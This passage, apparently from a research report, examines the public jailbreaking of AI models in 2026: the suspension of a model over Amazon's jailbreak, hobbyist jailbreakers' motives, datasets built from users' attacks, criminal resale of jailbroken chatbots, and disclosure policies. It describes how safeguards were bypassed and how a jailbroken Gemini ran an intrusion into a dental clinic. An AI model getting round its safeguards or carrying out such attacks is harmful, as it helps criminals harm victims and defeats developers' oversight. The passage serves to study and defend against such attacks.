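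The additional harmless coding requests that the classifier flags go to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, instead of being refused. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Anthropic's promise to reduce these false positives over the following weeks. Anthropic did not publish how many more there were, so it is impossible to say whether the patch's benefits outweighed the added false positives.

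Moussouris thought it was not. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that coding and debugging are defenders' daily work, and that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos. She expected other US companies to try to avoid similar orders by making their own safeguards oversensitive. Her argument is strongest for small organisations without security teams, which have the most to gain from a capable model. She gave no measurements of the harm either.

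The fallback also makes the patch's benefit harder to see. When Fable 5 blocks Amazon's requests, they go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. The patch could still be useful if it stops people from applying the technique to harder problems that only Fable 5 can solve.

Anthropic can narrow a margin as its classifiers improve. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and in August it retrained the biology classifier with more detailed rules about what to allow. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. The company gave no such figure for the classifier that covers hacking.

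On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in return to look for and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity.

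### Who responds to a jailbreak

Companies had previously decided for themselves whether to patch a jailbreak, ban its users or ignore it. Anthropic still handled Pliny's claim itself, with a statement to the press. But Amazon's finding drew in the Commerce and Treasury departments, the NSA, the national cyber director and the White House science office. They could cut off access to the whole model while Anthropic worked on a fix, which no outside jailbreaker could have done.

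The technical difference between the two jailbreaks does not fully explain this. Pliny's post was public and covered more subjects, while Amazon's test involved simple flaws that other models could find. But Amazon had documented its method, the NSA had checked the result, and a chief executive had taken it directly to a cabinet member. Anthropic's poor relationship with the administration may also have mattered. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection, but Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, questioned whether security concerns were the real motive. It is hard to tell from one case whether another company would have received the same order.

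Anthropic has since agreed to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and let it test the new safeguards. It is also developing its draft severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and has opened a programme for outsiders to report hacking-related jailbreaks. Other developers also face closer government involvement. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, but they did not link the delay to a jailbreak.

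The government's legal authority for the June order is uncertain. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the rule he cited concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, whereas the order covered all foreign nationals. The essay also questions whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user receives only answers, not the model's files. The government could reply that distillation lets a rival copy a model's abilities from its answers alone. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on similar grounds.

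The government has kept the power despite those doubts. In the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick reserved the right to bring them back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Kessler told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July that no formal review by other departments had been necessary, and that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

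## The view that jailbreakers are free safety testers

Amazon's researchers reported their jailbreak of Fable 5 privately, but hobbyists usually post theirs publicly. Many hobbyists see this as a public service, since they test commercial AI systems for free and both the companies and the public can learn from what they find.

### The case for many testers

Alex Albert, the student who ran Jailbreak Chat, defended jailbreaking in his newsletter in March 2023, a week after helping to create a jailbreak of GPT-4. OpenAI hires red-teamers to attack its models for months before a release, but he thought no hired team could find every weakness. In *Report #5* (Albert, 2023), he argued that "1000 people writing jailbreaks" would discover many more new methods than ten researchers in a lab. He published his prompts partly so that others could build on them, and he thought it better to find weaknesses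 now than in five years, when far more advanced models would be in public use.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, agreed with much of this. "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models," he wrote on Twitter that month. He expected the stakes to rise a great deal, making it critical for models to withstand determined attacks. Sean McGregor, founder of the Responsible AI Collaborative, told Getahun that OpenAI was treating ChatGPT as a "data operation" and that users' queries were helping to build its guardrails.

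Supporters also argue that publicity makes companies pay attention. According to Albert, the person who thought of the GPT-4 jailbreak had tried to contact OpenAI about it weeks earlier. Albert's public post drew more than 1.4 million views, and Brockman's remark about red-teaming, which accompanied one of Albert's jailbreak posts, came the same day. A public post may therefore have reached senior staff when a private message had not. However, OpenAI may not have fixed the weakness any sooner, and Albert believed the company already knew about many such flaws.

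A public jailbreak also lets people check a company's description of its safeguards for themselves. Jenna Burrell, research director at Data & Society, told Metz that jailbreaks are an early sign of how people will use AI tools in unintended ways. She placed jailbreakers in a Silicon Valley tradition of breaking new technology that goes back to the phone hackers of the 1950s. She considered most of what she saw "playful hacker behavior", but thought people could use the same methods for less playful purposes.

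### Who the early jailbreakers were

The most detailed evidence about jailbreakers' motives comes from *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023). In December 2022 and January 2023, the researchers interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. They began with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The video interviews averaged almost an hour, and the researchers asked participants to share their screens and demonstrate an attack.

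The study used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build an explanation from what people tell them instead of testing an existing hypothesis. The team tagged more than 2,000 passages with 265 different labels and grouped the labels into 16 categories. They stopped interviewing after 28 people because new interviews were adding little to the categories.

Participants included machine learning engineers, professors, an artist, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Some worked for Microsoft or Google. This range somewhat supports the idea that jailbreaking attracts people a company would not think to hire. Inie and colleagues also cite a 92-person experiment by Yu and colleagues. In it, users with no computing background jailbroke models effectively, although those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to do better.

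Inie and colleagues deliberately avoided exact counts, but they defined the words they used instead: "most" means more than 14 participants, "many" means 7 to 13, and "some" means 4 to 6. By that scale:

- Most attacked models simply for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one of them said.
- Many were worried about harm. One wanted the public to understand that OpenAI's chief executive did not have AI under control. Another wanted to warn developers that certain applications were unsafe to build, because nobody had a fix for prompt injection.
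- Many mentioned social credit, such as attention on Twitter.
- Some worked on a company's red team and some were researchers in security, safety or language processing. One participant without such a job hoped that somebody would offer one.

These groups overlap, and most participants did the work in their own time. When interviewers asked what they called the activity, six said "prompt engineering", four "red teaming", three "gaming" and two "jailbreaking". The researchers chose the term "red teaming" after analysing the interviews. Many participants were therefore playing a game that incidentally tested a product, though their discoveries may be no less useful for that.

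None of the 28 participants expressed any interest in causing harm or breaking the law, but this is weak evidence about jailbreakers in general. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that participants were unlikely to confess to a crime. They also studied people who shared their methods openly, and they included the absence of malice in their definition of red-teaming. Someone who quietly used a jailbreak for fraud would probably not have entered the sample and would not have counted as a red-teamer.

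The timing limits the study too. The interviews ended before DAN 5.0 went viral, so they describe the founders of the hobby better than the people who joined later. One participant thought the scene had perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter.

### From shared prompts to safety training

Jailbreakers serve as testers only if someone uses their results. OpenAI staff said in 2023 that they had added users' jailbreaks to the data for a future model. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 849 transcript* (2025), Pliny said some companies had trained their models on large synthetic datasets based on Pliny's prompts and the answers they produced. According to Pliny, this made the models somewhat harder to break with a single prompt, but some tweaking or a few more turns of conversation still worked. Pliny named no companies, and the claim is hard to check because leading developers keep their safety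 training data secret, even for models whose files they release.

Academic researchers have documented their methods in much more detail. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes how a team from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and two other universities turned users' jailbreaks into a public training set. The team took the single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two large collections of real chatbot conversations. They tried the prompts on a model with light safety training and kept the roughly 17,000 that got a harmful answer.

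The researchers then read about 200 of these prompts and identified 35 tactics. GPT-4 used that list to label tactics in the remaining prompts and to propose new ones. It found 105,438 uses of tactics, and the researchers merged those with similar definitions, leaving 5,688 distinct tactics. Earlier research had not systematically documented some of these, such as disguising a harmful request as humour. The researchers did the same with prompts from other sources.

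| Source of prompts | Prompts | Distinct tactics | Average tactics per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' conversations with chatbots | 16,854 | 5,688 | 6.3 |
| DAN collection of shared jailbreaks | 666 | 510 | 6.6 |
| PAIR, a program that writes jailbreaks | 400 | 162 | 4.6 |
| HH-RLHF, an older safety dataset from Anthropic | 500 | 66 | 1.8 |

The total for users' conversations is so high partly because there were so many of them. The other three samples are closer in size, so comparing them is fairer. The shared jailbreaks contained about three times as many distinct tactics as those from PAIR and almost eight times as many as the HH-RLHF prompts. This is good evidence that hobbyists were trying tactics that existing tests and training data lacked. Some of the gap with HH-RLHF is unsurprising, though, because people share jailbreaks for being elaborate, while a safety dataset also needs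 plain harmful requests.

To see whether this variety was useful, the researchers had a language model combine users' tactics into new attacks and compared these with PAIR's. They allowed 30 attempts per request and measured the share of requests for which each method found *i* different successful attacks, written ASR@*i*. The overall score was the average for one to five attacks:

(ASR@1 + ASR@2 + ASR@3 + ASR@4 + ASR@5) / 5

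Against GPT-4, the attacks built from users' tactics scored 60.1% and PAIR's scored 44.9%. On the usual measure, which needs only one success per request, the scores were nearly equal, at 79.9% and 78.6%. The users' tactics therefore mainly helped find further weaknesses after the first, which is close to what Albert had predicted about a thousand people writing jailbreaks.

The resulting training set, WildJailbreak, has about 262,000 pairs of prompts and responses. It contains harmful and harmless requests, each in both plain and disguised forms. The harmless ones teach a model not to refuse everything that resembles a jailbreak. In the team's experiments, models resisted both plain and disguised attacks better as they were trained on more of this data, with little or no loss of general ability. Other papers still use the set, including *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026).

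WildJailbreak draws on jailbreaking forums only indirectly. Its tactics came from users' chat logs. Some of those users had probably pasted in prompts from Reddit, but the researchers counted tactics without tracing their origins. Still, public jailbreaks commonly lead to defensive data. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who design or evaluate datasets for attacking models. Their motives for making a dataset included seeing jailbreaks "in the wild", and some derived the data from people's interactions with models.

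Defenders have also adopted jailbreakers' methods and hired from their community. One professional red-teamer told Inie and colleagues that the team had begun with a framework from academic research, then started over and done what "literally every Twitter user" had been doing. Albert joined Anthropic and helped test Claude 3 before its launch, according to *Claude Interpreter*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

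### The libertarian argument

Some jailbreakers don't want companies to fix what they find. Vice described the community in 2023 as stress-testing each new GPT model while fighting OpenAI's increasingly closed policies. Albert told VentureBeat that GPT-4's safety risks were "overplayed". He was troubled instead that a company was deciding the model's values in private, and he hoped jailbreaks would expose those choices.

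Pliny takes this much further. They told TWiT that "information wants to be free", an old hacker slogan, and that it probably should be, with perhaps a few exceptions. They also objected to companies acting as judges of morality. After hearing the interview, the education writer Stephen Downes (2025) asked in *elder-plinius* whether guardrails censor users as well as the AI itself.

The comparison with state censorship is loose because people can still look elsewhere when a company declines to answer a question. It becomes more persuasive if people come to depend on a few chatbots for most of what they know. Pliny argued that more than a billion people were already relying on these systems to think for them and deserved an "ingredient list", which is why Pliny publishes the system prompts they extract from commercial models. That is a good reason to let users see a company's instructions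 to its model, but a much weaker reason to give them all the information about weapons that the model can provide.

The libertarians also think guardrails make models worse. Pliny recalled that Claude's classifier kept blocking a chemistry professor's harmless research until Pliny jailbroke the model to get the information. Albert believed safety training made a model's writing repetitive, and told Metz that a jailbroken ChatGPT imitated Ernest Hemingway better. One of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed called the blandness of heavily patched models an "incurable LinkedIn brain condition". These are anecdotes and matters of taste, but the professor's complaint fits what Anthropic has said about its own false positives in biology.

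Pliny and John V of BASI believe safety work belongs in "meatspace", the physical world. Latent Space sums up their view of guardrails as "security theater". Pliny's example was methamphetamine. Authorities restrict purchases of pseudoephedrine, an ingredient, instead of trying to suppress every recipe. Such controls work best when a criminal needs something that is hard to get. They would do less to stop malware, which a person can write and use without buying anything suspicious.

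Pliny's main argument about malware was that a serious attacker who could not jailbreak a commercial model would switch to an open-weight one and retrain it. In February 2023, makers of the early DAN prompts had similarly told Getahun that open models would soon make the debate over guardrails obsolete. But Pliny conceded that the situation might be different if the leading companies were far ahead of open models. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 above every other model at hacking, so by Pliny's reasoning, the safeguards that separated it from Fable 5 could have been worthwhile while that lead lasted.

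The libertarian argument also conflicts with the free-testing argument. A tester publishes a jailbreak so that the company will fix the vulnerability, but Pliny's message to the labs about their models was to "set him free". If companies did train on Pliny's prompts, publishing them helped strengthen guardrails that Pliny considers harmful.

### Limits of volunteer testing

Many people who find a jailbreak never tell the company. Albert didn't report his before posting it. Supporters reply that a public post is a report, because companies can read it. Inie and colleagues found that many of the techniques their participants had demonstrated later stopped working on the most popular models, and they attributed this partly to the community's openness. The supporters' argument doesn't apply to jailbreaks that people share only in private Discord groups.

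Even a public post may be of little use to a company. Most participants in the interview study had no organised record of their prompts or the model's answers, and the community's knowledge was scattered around the internet, mostly in screenshots. An engineer who finds a screenshot still has to work out which version of the model it shows and how many attempts the user needed. Pliny told TWiT that they had made "plenty of responsible disclosures", but did not say how many or what the companies had done about them.

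The work is also mostly unpaid. Pliny said companies see public jailbreaks as "free data". But Pliny also seems to have said that providers had quickly banned them a few times, though the AI-generated transcript is garbled at that point. In April 2023 Albert called for a paid programme, which he thought would give people a much stronger incentive to push models to their limits. He suggested rewarding people whose jailbreaks OpenAI used to test its next model.

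Supporters can answer that most participants in the study enjoyed the work and that some people, like Albert, got jobs through it. This addresses fairness better than it addresses the quality of the testing. Apart from the professionals, most participants spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. That was enough in early 2023, but by 2025 some models took the UK AI Security Institute's experts seven hours to break, and volunteers who do it for fun will often give up sooner.

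Volunteers also choose targets that amuse them. Participants described games such as getting a model to explain how to raise the dead or turn the world into paper clips, but the harms they raised most often were misinformation, automated hacking and attacks on systems that take instructions in ordinary language. The best reply to this objection is that an exploit found while asking for a silly story may also produce dangerous answers. That reply is weaker where classifiers screen for particular subjects, because a silly story would never trigger them.

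The reply also doesn't cover failures that require no exploit. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that people who build attack datasets tend to overlook who is using a model and in what setting, and that risks also arise over several turns of conversation and across languages and cultures. Finding that a chatbot gives bad advice to a distressed teenager would earn a jailbreaker little recognition, so a company that relied on hobbyists would probably learn about the problem late.

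The most serious objection is that a public post reaches attackers at the same time as the company. One participant in the interview study recalled a reader who wished he had never publicised jailbreaks. Albert countered that a jailbreak prompt is far less serious than a flaw that exposes users' private data, which he thought people should always report confidentially. That view was reasonable for GPT-4 in 2023, but it is harder to apply to models that can give expert help with hacking or biology. Brockman had expected the stakes to rise in this way.

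Pliny accepts that there will be "chaos on the road" to a good outcome. Pliny wants as many people as possible to explore what models can do, including dangerous things, so that society can reduce the harm in the physical world. But attackers can read the results immediately, while new restrictions on what people can buy take time to pass and enforce.

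## The view that public jailbreaks spread the means of misuse

Critics of public jailbreaking think the help it gives attackers outweighs what companies learn from it. They worry mainly about people who could not write a jailbreak themselves but can use a published one, a much larger group than the people who write them.

### How a shared prompt spreads

An expert may need hours to find a jailbreak, but once a reusable prompt is public, anyone can paste it into a chatbot in under a minute. Users of ready-made bots, like those on FlowGPT, don't even need to paste a prompt.

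A patch doesn't remove copies of a jailbreak prompt that are already online. The oldest of five highly effective prompts that Shen and colleagues identified had been online for more than 240 days. People can still use a blocked prompt as a starting point for a variation. A patch also can't take back answers that people have already obtained. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that if somebody posts a powerful jailbreak on social media, others can use it to collect dangerous information before the company fixes it.

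That head start would help with some crimes more than others. If Anthropic is right that an amateur weapon builder would need help for weeks or months, a jailbreak that stopped working after two days would be of little use to such a person. A fraudster who wants one convincing script, however, could finish in an afternoon.

Each company patches only its own models, so weaker products stay exposed the longest. Even within one company, the AIM prompt still worked almost every time on GPT-3.5 after it began failing on most questions put to GPT-4. Differences between companies can be even larger, as FAR.AI's leaderboard showed with jailbreaks built mostly from public components. So a hobbyist who posts a jailbreak to embarrass one company may give readers a tool that works better on another company's model.

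### Underground services in 2023

Researchers began collecting evidence of criminal use early. For *Malla* (2024), Lin, Liao and colleagues searched 13,353 listings posted on nine underground marketplaces and forums from November 2022 to October 2023. They found 14 services that sold AI help with malware, phishing emails or scam websites. On FlowGPT and Poe, another site that hosts AI apps, they also found 198 free bots that would produce such material.

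The team recovered 182 jailbreak prompts, but only three came from the paid services. The other 179 came from the free bots, and it is unclear how many of these bots belonged to criminals. The team included a bot if a text classifier flagged its description and it gave at least one usable answer to the researchers' malicious requests. Hobbyists were posting jailbreak bots on FlowGPT in the same months, and many of those bots would have met both criteria. Lin and colleagues report that the recovered prompts resemble publicly shared jailbreaks, but this may be partly because hobbyists wrote some of the prompts in both groups.

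EscapeGPT, a service that cost $64.98 a month, is better evidence. Its network traffic suggested that it ran GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak added. The researchers got it to reveal part of its instructions, which included a persona closely matching one in a free public jailbreak. The seller had probably adapted the public version, though both could have been based on an older prompt.

These services often gave buyers poor results. The researchers collected 50 programs that nine services had written to exploit two known flaws in a piece of open-source software. Only 22 of the programs compiled, and none worked. Some did better against practice software that is vulnerable by design. In a survey of 83 people, respondents recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails as phishing, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. Some sellers may not have had a product. The researchers paid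 for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT and never received access, although WormGPT took in about $28,000 in under two months.

Lin and colleagues reported the free bots to both platforms in the autumn of 2023, but about 70% of those on Poe and 86% of those on FlowGPT were still available in March 2024. Only four of the nine paid services that the team had obtained still worked by then. Three had stopped because OpenAI retired the old models they ran on.

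### Kriminal and the resale of jailbroken access

Sellers in 2026 still mostly repackage other companies' models. Kriminal, a subscription chatbot for criminals, charges from $12.99 to $99 a month and has a website that anyone can find through Google. It promises answers without guardrails. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* concludes that Kriminal is a jailbreak on top of another company's model, which its operators deny.

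ThreatDown, a security company, found Kriminal's suppliers listed in code that the website sends to visitors' browsers, with Grok as the main model. The chatbot also identified itself as Grok when asked, and it disclosed a jailbreak prompt that its operators add to every request. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) treats the agreement between these two findings as the most reliable part of the research. The code is much stronger evidence than the chatbot's answer, because chatbots are often wrong about their own identity, and this one identified itself as Grok 4 while the code listed versions of Grok 3.

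The evidence that Kriminal uses Claude is weaker. Its code includes Claude as an option for long documents but does not show how the operators got access, and the chatbot's answers did not confirm that it uses Claude. How much people use the service is also unclear. The operators claim more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, which would be only about eight messages per user. Neither ThreatDown nor SecureWorld identifies a crime committed with the service.

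ThreatDown read the jailbreak prompt but did not trace where it came from. The prompt's general approach is old and widely known, so the operators could have copied it from a forum or written it themselves.

The argument also applies to people who buy access to a jailbroken model from a reseller, since they don't have to find a jailbreak or even know that the service uses one. If a patch breaks the jailbreak prompt, the seller can replace it for every subscriber at once. But a company that supplies the seller can cut off all those subscribers by closing the seller's account, at least until the seller opens another. ThreatDown thinks this is difficult because each supplier sees only its own part of the operation. The payment firm, for example, sees a cryptocurrency transfer but not what the customer bought.

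Kriminal is one of several such services. Google Cloud reports that Xanthorox, marketed as an independent model, relies partly on jailbroken commercial ones. Rapid7 reports that WormGPT's creator closed the original in August 2023, but ThreatDown found a service using the name among the storefronts it examined in 2026. Other sellers offer access without a jailbreak, so their customers still have to get past the safeguards. Sophos found people on underground markets selling keys, the codes that let software use a model, for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

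Prices have hardly changed since Lin and colleagues found services costing between $5 and $199, but the models have improved enormously, and jailbreaking one now unlocks far more. In 2023 the services wrote exploits that failed, whereas criminals now have models that can run parts of an operation on their own. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* describes a market that had moved from experiments to industrial-scale crime by the end of 2025, though the company expected steady improvement in 2026 rather than a sudden jump. ThreatDown also sees malicious AI moving offline, onto criminals' own computers, where no company can patch a model or close an account.

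### Two Russian-speaking criminals

Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* gives the clearest example of a criminal using jailbroken AI day to day. It describes a Russian speaker who posed as an American patriot on Telegram. The security company found his working files, which he had left exposed online. He had jailbroken Google's Gemini and used it to write posts for about 17,000 subscribers, guess passwords and plan a cryptocurrency fraud. He broke into 29 website administrator accounts and at least one company, and emptied at least one person's cryptocurrency wallets.

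Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes his session logs from March and April 2026, in which he controlled eight computers at a dental clinic by typing requests to Gemini in Russian. When security software began blocking his connections, Gemini set up a new control server in six minutes and fixed the errors itself. Gemini wrote 89% of the text in the logs.

He seems to have written the jailbreak himself. He built it up over several conversations and kept it in a text file that Gemini's command-line tool loaded each time he ran it. He may have learned the idea from others, since people can learn an approach from a public collection without copying its wording. Trend Micro warns that criminals could easily share such files on forums, but does not report that he did so.

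Even this jailbreak did not work every time. Gemini refused to build a program that would spread itself across a network, and he moved on to other tasks. Somebody with more skill might have persisted. His cryptocurrency scheme also collapsed before it made significant money.

Another Russian speaker, known as Trim, did share his methods. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) reports that on 13 March 2026 he posted a jailbreak guide for Claude Opus on a Russian-language crime forum. He said he was new and wanted to earn trust before selling anything, and another user soon confirmed that the methods worked. On 21 June he returned with an automated tool for finding weaknesses in websites, built around Claude Opus 4.8, and offered free access to its first 50 testers.

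This closely matches what critics fear. Trim's skill became a guide for strangers and, about three months later, a product that people could use without that skill. He also told readers which models to try when Claude refused, so he was counting on weaker safeguards elsewhere. But he shared his guide with other criminals rather than on a hobbyists' forum. Maor relies on posts that Trim also used to advertise himself, and names no victims of the tool.

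Trim may have used text from the hobbyists. He wrote that his tool used an altered version of leaked instructions for Claude Fable 5, and earlier in June Pliny had posted what they said was that model's system prompt. But Maor does not name the source of the leak, and others with access to Fable 5 could have extracted the same text.

The leak probably also mattered less than Maor suggests. Anthropic's classifiers do not depend on the system prompt, which he calls the main thing that stops Fable 5 from helping criminals. Trim's tool ran on a different model in any case.

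### Training in Boko Haram

The most serious reports of organised misuse concern Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members for a study published in July 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises her findings: both main factions used ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots to plan attacks, maintain weapons and design explosive devices.

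Former members said that foreign operatives linked to Islamic State had visited camps between 2023 and 2025 to train commanders. One session drew 30 to 50 people. The trainers brought laptops and taught commanders how to write prompts and jailbreak the models, and they continued to help when a chatbot refused a request. Chow (2026) reports in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* that the group used AI throughout 2024 and as late as mid-2025. According to ASIS International, the factions set up AI teams of five to 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally had to pass their questions up to commanders or these teams.

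These accounts are detailed, but former members can misremember or exaggerate, and those who only passed questions to commanders may not have known whether the commanders needed a jailbreak. HSToday notes that some of the group's requests were for general information that also had harmless uses. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible, but interviewees did describe practical gains, such as stronger explosives and better use of small units.

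Some of the advice that terrorist groups got from chatbots was disastrous. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* recounts how one faction used AI to learn to jump trenches on motorcycles, as in a film. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* warns that claims about AI and terrorism often rest on imagined worst cases rather than demonstrated use, and expects AI's effect to be cumulative. Juelich's interviews are evidence of actual use, and most of what they describe fits that expectation.

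Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Boko Haram as a reason to fix jailbreaks urgently. The case supports that urgency, but it is much weaker evidence against public forums. The methods reached the camps through a private network, and nobody has established where the trainers learned them. The commanders also received repeated visits and technical support, which they would probably not have needed if a prompt from Reddit had been enough. However, a trainer could collect public jailbreaks and teach them in person to people who would never have found them online.

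### Tracing a prompt to its source

Of these cases, EscapeGPT comes closest to linking a public jailbreak to a criminal product, but the link is only a resemblance. To establish such a link, an investigator would need the offender's exact prompt and an earlier public prompt that shares enough unusual wording with it to rule out coincidence.

Investigators seldom see the prompts behind a phishing email or a piece of malware, because the finished product does not contain the conversation that produced it. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) gives the example of VoidLink, a malware framework so well made that analysts first attributed it to a team. They discovered that a single developer had built it with AI only after the developer made a security mistake. Jailbreaks that develop over a whole conversation are even harder to trace, because there may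 be no single text to match.

Many incidents of misuse may not involve a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) includes cases of data extortion with AI coding agents, the sale of ransomware written by AI, and North Koreans who used AI to hold remote technology jobs under false pretences. A fraudulent employee may ask for the same programming help as an honest one, so a model has no obvious reason to refuse.

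Reports of two attacks raise similar doubts, because neither identifies a shared jailbreak. McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) cites a finding by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism that a group aligned with Al Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion in Delhi in November 2025. SecurityBuzz's *Criminal AI Is Easier to Find—and Harder to Monitor* describes an intruder who used Claude in January 2026 to explore the network of a Mexican water utility. Security staff also map networks, so the intruder may have needed only a plausible reason for the request.

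AI companies are best placed to fill this gap because they hold the conversations. They could compare prompts from banned accounts with dated public collections and publish the number of matches without revealing any of the prompts. The similarity measure that Shen and colleagues used would catch close copies but miss thoroughly reworded jailbreaks.

Even a count of the known cases could not show what share of public jailbreaks leads to harm, because people who give up after a refusal cause no incident and careful people who succeed may never be discovered. The known cases also overrepresent careless offenders, such as the man who left his files exposed, and crimes serious enough for someone to investigate. A novice who used a copied prompt for a small fraud would probably not appear in a threat report.

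### The community's reply

Jailbreakers answer that serious criminals have private methods and other models, so removing public prompts would mostly take tools away from hobbyists and researchers. Several of these cases support that argument. The Telegram fraudster apparently made his own jailbreak, and Boko Haram had private trainers. At least four of the services that Lin and colleagues studied in 2023 ran on models that would answer anything without a jailbreak.

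The reply applies best to people with skill, money or connections. The diffusion argument is about people who have none of these and may depend on what they can find by searching. Private and public methods also overlap. Trim's guide was private until he posted it, and EscapeGPT's seller probably began with a public prompt.

Criminals' choices also suggest that the alternatives to jailbroken commercial models are not as good. Kriminal's operators pay for Grok although they could run an open-weight model themselves, and Trim listed a model with its refusals removed as a last resort. But criminals may prefer commercial models as much for convenience as for ability, so these choices alone do not show how much a jailbreak helps them.

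## The view that reporting channels decide the outcome

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued, partly from their own attempts to report jailbreaks, that the same discovery can lead to a fix or to misuse, depending on whether its finder has a safe place to report it. Their view concerns the choice a jailbreaker faces before posting, whereas supporters and critics of public jailbreaking mostly argue about prompts already posted.

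In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, emailed SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, about a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers. One, which he had partly redacted, gave step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

SpaceXAI may have acted without telling him. At least one universal jailbreak that worked reliably on Grok that autumn had almost stopped working by the second half of 2026. But someone who reports a jailbreak and hears nothing back can't know whether to wait, try again or warn somebody else.

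Amazon's finding about Claude Fable 5 was probably less dangerous, but it reached a cabinet secretary and led to the model's suspension. Adam Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, falls in between. It tests models for many developers before release and has contacts at others. Gleave says companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act.

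### The compromise in software

Software researchers and companies argued for years over who should decide when to make a flaw public. A researcher who told only the company might wait indefinitely for a fix, while one who published immediately exposed everyone using the product to attack. Coordinated disclosure gives the company time to fix the flaw before a set date, when the researcher can publish it.

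The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has acted as a go-between since 1988. It accepts reports of flaws, tells every affected company, helps them arrange fixes and then publishes an advisory. Its general policy is to publish 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix exists. The companies can ask for more time, but none of them can suppress the finding permanently.

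Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that bug bounties have started to weaken this arrangement, because many now require a non-disclosure agreement with no end date. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bounty, asks them why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Researchers can also abandon the arrangement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher who recently published six flaws in Microsoft products as a warning to companies that make legal threats or go back on promises.

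### Safe harbour and flaw reports

In April 2023, OpenAI started a bug bounty that paid up to $20,000 but excluded problems with what its models say. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, the company told people to submit those through a separate form. It said such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and that specialists must do a great deal of research to investigate them.

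This left jailbreakers with no reward and little protection. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed two kinds of safe harbour, in which companies would promise not to sue people who tested their models in good faith and not to suspend their accounts. The second promise probably matters more in practice, because a company has to decide to sue someone, while its automated tools can flag a tester's account before any employee has looked at it.

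Under its current terms, Anthropic makes only the first promise, and it isn't clear that jailbreakers can rely on it. In the May 2026 policy for its public software bug bounty, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that it judges to be in good faith and in line with the policy. The promise does not mention account bans. Jailbreaks are out of scope under the same policy, but Anthropic invites people to report them by email. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, similarly excludes adversarial testing of models but welcomes reports of jailbreaks.

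Anthropic would have little reason to sue someone over a report it had asked for. But a cautious researcher could read both documents and still be unsure whether making the discovery had broken the rules.

Longpre returned with a broader proposal in March 2025. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) introduced a paper in which 34 authors from machine learning, law, security, social science and policy called for a standard report form with rules of conduct for testers. They also called for company disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of AI flaw and protect the people who report them, and for shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone affected.

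The shared infrastructure is the largest departure from what companies already did. Most bounties are designed for flaws in one company's product, but a jailbreak that works on one chatbot often works on its competitors. Myers reports in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* that the team planned a prototype website for reports and was discussing a trial of a "Disclosure Coordination Center" with possible partners.

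### CERT/CC's notices on named jailbreaks

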